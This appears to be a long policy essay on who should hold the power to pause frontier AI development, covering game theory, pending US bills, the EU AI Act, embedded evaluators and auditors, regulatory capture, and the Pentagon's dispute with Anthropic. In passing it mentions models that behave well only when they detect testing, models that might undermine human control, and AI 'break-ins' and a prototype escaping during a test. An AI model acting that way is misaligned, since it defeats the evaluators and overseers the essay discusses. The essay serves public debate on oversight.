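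These points count against companies more than they support government. If the problem is that executives profit from continuing development, then anyone without a stake in the company would be a better choice, including a panel of scientists. The case for government in particular depends on one of the other two arguments.

### Collective action

Suppose that two companies each have to choose whether to pause or race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

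| | Company B pauses | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A gets a higher payoff by racing, whether company B pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

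This can happen even if neither company is greedy or careless and both sincerely sign a statement asking for a slowdown. Promises don't help either, because even if A is certain that B will keep its word, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing.

Now suppose that a government fines any company that races an amount F, and detects racing with probability q. The expected fine is then qF. If its rival pauses, a company gets 4 − qF from racing and 3 from pausing. If its rival races, it gets 2 − qF from racing and 1 from pausing. Pausing is therefore the better choice in both cases if qF is greater than 1.

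A fine of 3 with a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter racing because the expected fine, qF, is 1.5, but a fine of 10 with a 5% chance of detection isn't, because qF is only 0.5. A large fine can therefore deter less than a smaller one if nobody inspects the data centres. The White House accord imposes no fine, so F is zero, and by this arithmetic companies would still gain from racing even if auditors detected every breach.

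The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have fined a developer up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order. A developer that ignored a 90-day order for all 90 days would face a fine of at most $900 million for a single violation, or an expected fine of at most $450 million if the chance of detection were 50%. A company that expected to earn more than that from a three-month lead would still gain financially by ignoring the order. But the bill also made wilful violations a crime, and the threat of a criminal charge may deter executives more than a fine would.

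A private contract could also fine companies that break a pause, as in Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and the company with the most to gain by racing has the least reason to sign. A government can fine that company anyway, which is probably the best reason to prefer government to an agreement among developers. Amodei accepts a version of this argument. He writes in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

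This conclusion depends on the payoffs. If Anthropic meant what it said in June about pausing when its rivals verifiably do, its payoff for racing alone must be below 3, say 2.5. It then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. Such a company needs reliable evidence about its rivals more than the threat of a fine, so government inspectors would be useful even if they never punished anyone.

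A company might also believe that racing is better for everybody. Mark Zuckerberg's public opposition to restricting superintelligence suggests he holds a similar view. Such a company doesn't think it is in a dilemma, so a fine wouldn't help it escape one. The government would be overruling the company, and would have to rely on the legitimacy argument to justify that.

Finally, a fine works only on companies within the government's reach. If A is American and B is Chinese, a US fine can make A pause while B keeps racing, which leaves A with 1 and B with 4. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had this outcome in mind when he said that the United States couldn't pause.

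### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law. They differ most in what has to happen before a model is blocked.

Under licensing, a developer can't release a model until a public authority approves it, whereas under a system of emergency orders the developer can go ahead until an official finds that the model is dangerous. The two methods give the same result when the evidence is clear, but often it won't be. In those cases, a licensing authority can hold the model back by not approving it, while an official who needs a finding of danger may have to let it through.

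| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What stops a model | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Lack of approval | Unacceptable danger, judged by the Commerce Secretary |
| Stage | Development, internal use and release (July version) | Release | Internal use and release, with possible limits on the pace of development |
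| Status in early December 2026 | Revised summary published | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original, which went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of them, Representative Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with Trahan, is not formally on the new bill, though the two are still talking. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, a major concession to the industry, but the revised bill would not override stronger state laws.

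The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how an emergency order would have worked under the July bill. The largest developers would each have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. If that organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable only with a new finding.

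A provisional order followed directly by a final one could stop a model for 135 days before the Secretary had to make the case again. Each order would have to list the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. A developer that disagreed could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

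This procedure covers all five decisions, while the accord covers far fewer. It would also apply to a model that a company keeps for itself, like the OpenAI prototype. But the Secretary couldn't use it to order anything like the six-month halt proposed in the 2023 letter. The Secretary would need evidence that a particular model was about to contribute to a catastrophe, not just a general worry that models are improving too fast.

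The requirement to hire a verifier also had a gap, because it applied only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A new company that had spent $20 billion of its investors' money on AI and sold almost nothing would be exempt, although the Secretary could still issue an order against its models.

Schiff introduced the licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does when it holds models back. That would help developers in one respect, because they would know the procedure. But approval applies to release, so a company wouldn't need it for a model it never meant to release.

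Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a current Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The sponsors also promise due process for developers and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs makes the conflict-of-interest argument for the bill: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."

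SAFE is also the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing frontier models, could make companies set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. With these powers, the government could slow the whole industry without first proving that any one model was about to cause disaster.

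The drawback is that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress had passed it in early December 2026, most of its provisions would not have taken effect until June 2028. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By his account, AI models had needed only four years to go from struggling to write a single sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the leading developers.

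Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because regulators can't enforce standards that nobody has written. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI's proposals for federal law read as a list of obligations but are really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". Verification is one such prerequisite. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that there is no established market of private organisations that can do verification, and concludes that government will have to do it at first. That favours SAFE, which uses government evaluators, over the two bills that rely on independent organisations.

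Other members of Congress have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Homeland Security Department could then order them to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna planned to go further with a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, backed by criminal penalties, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Khanna's plan is the closest of these proposals to a true pause because it would stop work until government put safeguards in place, though it would cover only one kind of research.

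Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which probably helps all three bills, but President Trump could still veto them.

### Powers that governments already have

For now, the US government relies mostly on cooperation. President Trump's executive order of early June 2026 provides for voluntary review of frontier models before release. It also directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws "in voluntary collaboration with AI developers", according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

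Voluntary review can be hard to refuse, as Anthropic and OpenAI found that summer when the government held up their models. A developer has good reason to cooperate on one product if it knows the government can hold back the next. The administration has also begun to press companies on auditing, with a White House task force, the "SI Force", giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. None of this sets a rule for when the government may stop a model and when it must allow the model's release, which is the main thing a statute would add.

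The European Union has such a statute, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine therefore rises with turnover, unlike the fixed daily amounts in the FRONTIER Act.

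It is less clear whether these powers cover tests inside a company. By mid-October, after the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could keep a finished model out of Europe but could do little about a prototype that escapes during a test in California. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, which suggests it may not accept the lawyers' reading.

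### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei wants government to have more power over developers and still opposes a general pause. Anthropic could host embedded evaluators, the first step of his September plan, without anyone's help, but only government could require them of everyone else. In November Amodei followed the plan with five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
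2. They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would pace the frontier as a whole.

Several proposals build on a framework that Anthropic published in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the framework's requirements. The government could block risky models. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also hire an independent evaluator, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing the most lenient one.

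The newest idea, the speed limit, would legally require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which, as Parekh notes, is far shorter than what Amodei wants the law to require. The gap illustrates how little a developer is willing to give up by itself, which makes sense in the two-company game because a company that waits loses ground only if its rivals don't wait too.

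To illustrate how much the wait could slow development, suppose that a developer needs six months to build each generation of models and that all progress stops during the wait. Four generations would normally take 24 months. They would take about 34 months with a 75-day wait after each, and about 26 months with a 14-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait.

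The wait is in effect a short, recurring pause on one use of a new model. Amodei objects to stopping development altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely.

The first reason is a serious objection to a pause by democracies alone. It is a much weaker objection to a pause that China also observes, and Anthropic itself said in June that the world should have the option of a verified global pause. Amodei's position is compatible with that statement if he means that such a pause is not currently achievable.

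The second reason matters personally to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But it also counts against pacing. In September he hoped that slowing down might add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and some patients would wait longer for treatments during that time too. Some of the benefits keep arriving under pacing, which is an advantage over a pause, but the difference is one of degree.

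The third reason is a technical judgement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which would lose a great deal if the judgement were wrong. Karpf would presumably say that Amodei should not be the one to make it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been coolly received outside Anthropic, but Congress could use them without sharing his view of a pause. A regulator with the power to enforce a 90-day wait would already have much of what it needed to enforce a longer one.

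## The case for giving the decision to independent experts

A regulator with the power to halt training would still have to know when to use it. The trigger for a pause is usually a technical finding, for example that a model can help someone make a pathogen, or that it behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Most members of Congress can't judge such a finding from the test report. Supporters of expert control conclude that people who can judge the evidence should have the main say, provided they work for neither a developer nor a politician.

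Developers employ plenty of people who can interpret the evidence, but the companies lose money by pausing. Voters would notice falling share prices and delayed products immediately, but they wouldn't see a disaster that a pause had prevented. An official facing an election therefore has a reason to delay a pause until afterward. Public pressure can also lead an official to block a harmless model after a frightening news story.

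Many countries dealt with a similar temptation by making their central banks independent. A government that controls interest rates may cut them before an election and leave the inflation to its successor. So the legislature sets a goal, such as stable prices, and a board of specialists decides how to reach it. For AI, elected officials would decide how much risk the public should bear, and experts would judge whether a model exceeded that limit. This answers much of the legitimacy argument, because voters could still remove the people who make the value judgement.

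Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way a central bank can measure inflation every month. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but the essay gives a personal view. If Cotra is right, the finding that starts a pause will often be a judgement call, so it matters a great deal how much power the experts have and who picks them.

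### Advising, certifying and deciding

Independent experts could have any of three roles. They could advise whoever makes the decision, certify each model as acceptable before it can go ahead, or decide themselves when to order a halt and when to lift it.

Drug regulation shows why it matters whether experts advise or certify. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration asked 11 outside advisers whether the one successful trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was good enough to be the main evidence that it worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug seven months later anyway, which it could not have done if the advisers' certification had been required.

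| | Experts advise | Experts certify | Experts decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the trigger | They suggest tests and thresholds | They apply a standard, and may also write it | They set it |
| Ordering the halt | Somebody else does | A model waits until they approve it | They order it |
| Checking compliance | They report what they see | They inspect before approving | They inspect, or appoint inspectors |
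| Punishing breaches | Bad publicity | They withdraw approval | They impose whatever penalties the law allows |
| Lifting the halt | They give an opinion | They approve the model | They lift it |

Certifying gives experts a lot of control over individual models but less over a general pause. A certifier who wanted to stop the whole industry for six months would have to refuse every model, including the safe ones.

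A law can also require evaluation but leave the evaluators as advisers. OpenAI's proposal for federal law would require CAISI, the government's testing body, to evaluate a model before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI couldn't block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An agency with too few staff to meet the deadline therefore couldn't delay a release. This fits the view in OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes should settle the pace of AI, "informed by a robust understanding of frontier capabilities".

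Hardly anyone has proposed letting outside experts make all five decisions. Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor comes closest, but it would have no power over a developer that refused to sign its contract.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are advisers with unusually good access. Amodei wants them to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

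Six days after his September essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work of testing Anthropic's models and safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years. Anthropic also admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture itself, though it says pooled or government funding would be better.

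A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

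METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two organizations defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

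METR's earlier terms were worse. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It didn't use that right, and the three reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 before METR signed off on it (METR, 2026).

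Companies can still redact much of the evidence behind an independent assessment. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers can't follow the full reasoning, so they now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

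In a pause, embedded evaluators could do one of the five jobs well, which is checking whether a company has stopped. If Anthropic announced that it had halted a training run, six people with access to its internal tools would be well placed to notice if the run was still going, but they couldn't order Anthropic to stop it.

### External auditors

The White House accord of 29 September promised external audits but set no dates. On 3 December the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, agreed on deadlines with the six companies that had signed the accord. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model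 safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the deadlines, like the rest of the accord, are voluntary, although the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The deadlines also come in an odd order. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December but have until the end of January to write the standards for the controls the auditors will check. The Chinese technology site IT Home noted that the "key areas" the controls must cover are still not fully defined. An auditor who starts in early January may have little to audit. Early hiring could be useful if the auditors help write the standards, but then they would be checking their own work.

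How much an audit reveals depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors with deep access to non-public information, and finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A company that secretly broke a pause would be trying to deceive its auditor, so catching it would require something close to the highest level. The accord does not require a company to pay for more than the lowest.

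### Private verifiers that compete

A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. To prevent this, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that private firms regulate AI companies and that government regulate those firms.

Under a system of licensed private regulators, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every developer has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government checks their results and takes away the licences of those that fall short. A private regulator could pay higher salaries than a public agency can, and could probably change an outdated test faster.

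Several bills use parts of this design. The licensed verifiers in the original FRONTIER Act would have been advisers, because only the Commerce Secretary could stop a model. The MONITOR Act comes closer to certification, since a model needs approval before release. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have let AI developers choose to be certified by private bodies and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

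Regulatory markets work best when government can see the outcomes, but catastrophes are too rare for it to judge regulators that way. Suppose the government's limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year. A strict regulator keeps its clients at that level, while a lax one lets them run a risk of 1%. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, under the strict regulator and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, under the lax one, so both will probably have perfect records. The lax one will also be cheaper, so it will probably have more clients.

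Government could test the regulators more directly by giving them models with deliberately planted dangers and counting how many they found. It could also take the choice of regulator away from developers, as would Anthropic's proposed system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. That would remove much of the regulators' incentive to be lenient, but also some of the competition that was supposed to make private regulators better than a government agency.

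### Scientific panels and scientific consensus

Scientific panels have less power than any of these bodies, but they can draw on experts from many countries. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and publish a yearly report that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also summarises research without recommending what governments should do. About 30 countries nominated experts to advise on it.

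Neither group could run a pause. They can't inspect developers, and a yearly report is too slow when new models come out every few weeks. Bengio's team began publishing shorter updates between editions in 2025 for that reason. But a panel could help decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to trigger a pause. If scientists agree on that threshold before anyone knows which developer will reach it first, that developer can't easily complain that it was set to hurt them. Rival governments might also accept a threshold more readily from a panel they both helped choose than from the other side's security agency.

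The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would give scientists far more power. Its proposed ban would end only with "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in", so scientists would in effect certify that the work is safe, and the public would separately have to want it. This division is sensible because scientists wouldn't have to judge whether the benefits are worth the risk.

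But the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether a consensus exists, or what share of scientists would count as one. Requiring a consensus also favours the doubters. If 60% of experts think a project is safe and 40% don't, there is no broad consensus and the ban stays. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have needed a finding of imminent danger to stop the same project. A panel split this way would probably not have provided one, so the work could have continued.

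### Whether the evaluators are independent

All of these designs depend on the experts being independent. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that, as OpenAI and Anthropic give outside evaluators more work, people are questioning the field's independence as well as its science.

Karpf begins with what embedded evaluators would be paid. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and its competitors offer top engineers eight or nine figures. If evaluators earn similar salaries, Karpf expects the money to come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, they will do the same work as the people at the next desk for about $80,000, and will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. An evaluator who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody at Anthropic suggests it. Karpf thinks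 evaluators will either use the job as a route into the industry or be "utterly outmatched".

Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, illustrates what independence requires. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit services. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose Enron, but the partners who handled the account could not. Accenture earns about $70 billion a year and could easily manage without Anthropic's money. Faculty, which does the evaluating, might find that harder. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it an interest in good news about the technology.

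After Enron collapsed, Congress limited the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also barred a firm from auditing a company whose finance chief had worked on that audit within the past year. Similar rules for AI evaluators would deal with part of Karpf's objection, although they wouldn't close the gap in pay.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the case against METR in particular. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties to a client would have to withdraw. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free tokens (the units in which developers sell the use of their models), which Gyges values at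 millions of dollars.

Gyges also traces some of METR's money back to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR from the start, but admits to having no proof.

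METR says it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. It also acknowledges receiving "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

The tokens seem the least worrying of these ties, since nobody can test a model without using it, and a government could pay for them. The social ties are harder to deal with because AI safety is a small field, and a rule that excluded everyone with friends at the companies would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. METR's conduct is some evidence against capture. Its October review found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, at a time when Anthropic could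 have vetoed the review. But this record covers only a short period, and a nonprofit that depends on a company for access could become more cautious later.

Gyges' criticism is partly aimed at a role METR has not claimed. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim to audit anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Amodei, not METR, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

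Some people who worry about extinction from AI think that even honest evaluators do harm. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations, the safety community's flagship project, have ended up helping the companies. An outside test can make a developer look responsible while it keeps building more dangerous models. A commenter on the essay replied that evaluators' work had often been instrumental in getting AI regulations passed. Both could be right, since a government may need the tests to write a good law and a company may use them to argue that no law is necessary.

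Gyges' point about authority matters more than staffing and friendships. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Doing so would be embarrassing, and METR could tell the public, but the evaluators would still lose their access. A bank can't expel its supervisors, who have a legal right to see its records and can order it to change what it does. Lying to them is a crime. Banks pay for much of this supervision through compulsory fees, so evaluators can be paid by the industry and still be independent, but the arrangement is much more dangerous when the company being examined can stop paying.

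Legal authority doesn't guarantee good supervision. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, but they didn't make the bank fix them in time. An AI evaluator with the same powers might also hesitate to use them, but METR doesn't have those powers at all. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would have legal authority, as bank supervisors do, and would be independent of the developers but not of the government.

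### Who chooses the experts

Even experts with no money at stake can disagree about the risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* found that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Whoever chooses which experts decide therefore has a large influence on whether a pause happens.

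Suppose that 40% of qualified experts would halt a certain project. A panel of nine, drawn at random and voting by majority, would halt it about 27% of the time. A president who knew the candidates' views could guarantee either result by appointing five people who favored it. All nine members would still be real experts, and the public might never notice that they hadn't been chosen at random.

The developers shouldn't choose the panel's members, for the reasons Karpf gives. Scientists could choose each other, but someone would have to decide who counts as a scientist in this field, and many of the best-qualified people work for developers or used to. That leaves elected governments, so politicians would still have some influence. They would at least be choosing before anyone knew which model or company the panel would have to judge. Long, staggered terms, like the 14-year terms of Federal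 Reserve governors, would also make it harder for one president to fill every seat.

It would also help to appoint people who are known to disagree and to publish the dissenters' reasons. A government might respond to a five-to-four vote with a short halt and more tests, and to a unanimous vote with a long halt. This approach would suit advisers better than certifiers, who eventually have to say yes or no.

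## The case against giving anyone the power to pause

Some critics oppose giving companies, governments or experts the power to pause AI because they think the power itself is dangerous. Leading developers might use it to hold back smaller rivals, a government might use it to punish a company it disliked, and a temporary halt might become permanent.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious regulatory capture. He argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are now building (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

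Suppose compliance costs every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with sales of $50 billion, but half of revenue for a startup with sales of $100 million. The startup would probably close or sell itself to a bigger company, even if lawmakers never intended that.

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks Anthropic is deliberately following a loop in which it releases the most capable model it can, publishes a report on how dangerous capable models are, and then demands rules that only a handful of developers can afford. Trent accepts that the security risks are real but objects to the remedy. Some people who want regulation share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

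Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that Amodei had already answered this charge in a post on X in August, after Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He said that SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, exempts any company with less than $500 million in revenue. He also wants to limit the pace of the best models "while not constraining those who are catching up".

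One way to test these claims is to look at which developers each rule would burden. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor would burden the leading developers most, and wouldn't affect a startup that trains no frontier models. A threshold in the law could exclude the small custom models that Sacks worries about. But safety advocates worry about some small models too, since people can download them and remove the safeguards.

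A limit on pace could shrink or widen the leading company's advantage, depending on its design. If a law slowed only the most advanced models, the companies behind would catch up. If it halved everyone's speed, a developer that was six months ahead would be twelve months ahead, because its rivals would need twice as long to make the same progress. Amodei says he wants the first kind of law, but a company that wanted to protect its lead could lobby for the second and also call it pacing.

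The capture argument is strongest for open-weight models. Anthropic can add a filter to a model that it runs on its own servers, or cut off a customer who misuses it. A developer that has published its model's parameters can do neither. Anthropic could therefore meet a rule requiring every powerful model to have safeguards that users can't remove, but an open-weight developer might not be able to. Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, and his company would benefit if they failed, which is a good reason for someone else to write the tests. The safeguard rule could still be right for a model that is dangerous enough.

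### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Another worry is abuse by the state, which stopped being hypothetical in 2026. The Defense Department had used Claude for military purposes since 2024. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and that the government refused any restrictions. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for those purposes. The dispute was mainly over whether a supplier could set limits at all.

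The government could have bought its AI elsewhere. Instead, on 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, a label usually kept for companies from adversary countries. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's lawyers later narrowed the ban, telling the court that contractors could go on using Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

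Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A challenge under one law goes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The other case began before a trial judge in California.

The California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March. On 8 April the Washington court refused to temporarily block the designation before it. According to MeriTalk, the court's three judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a war, and sided with the military.

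The final rulings conflicted too. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation in her case and wrote that the government's record justifying its actions was "slim". According to Metz, Anthropic had argued in that lawsuit that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration. The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk for a military that depended on them.

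Thayer (2026) makes a reasonable case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A commander could discover during an operation that the software won't carry out a lawful request. That risk is a reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why a contractor shouldn't use Claude for unrelated business.

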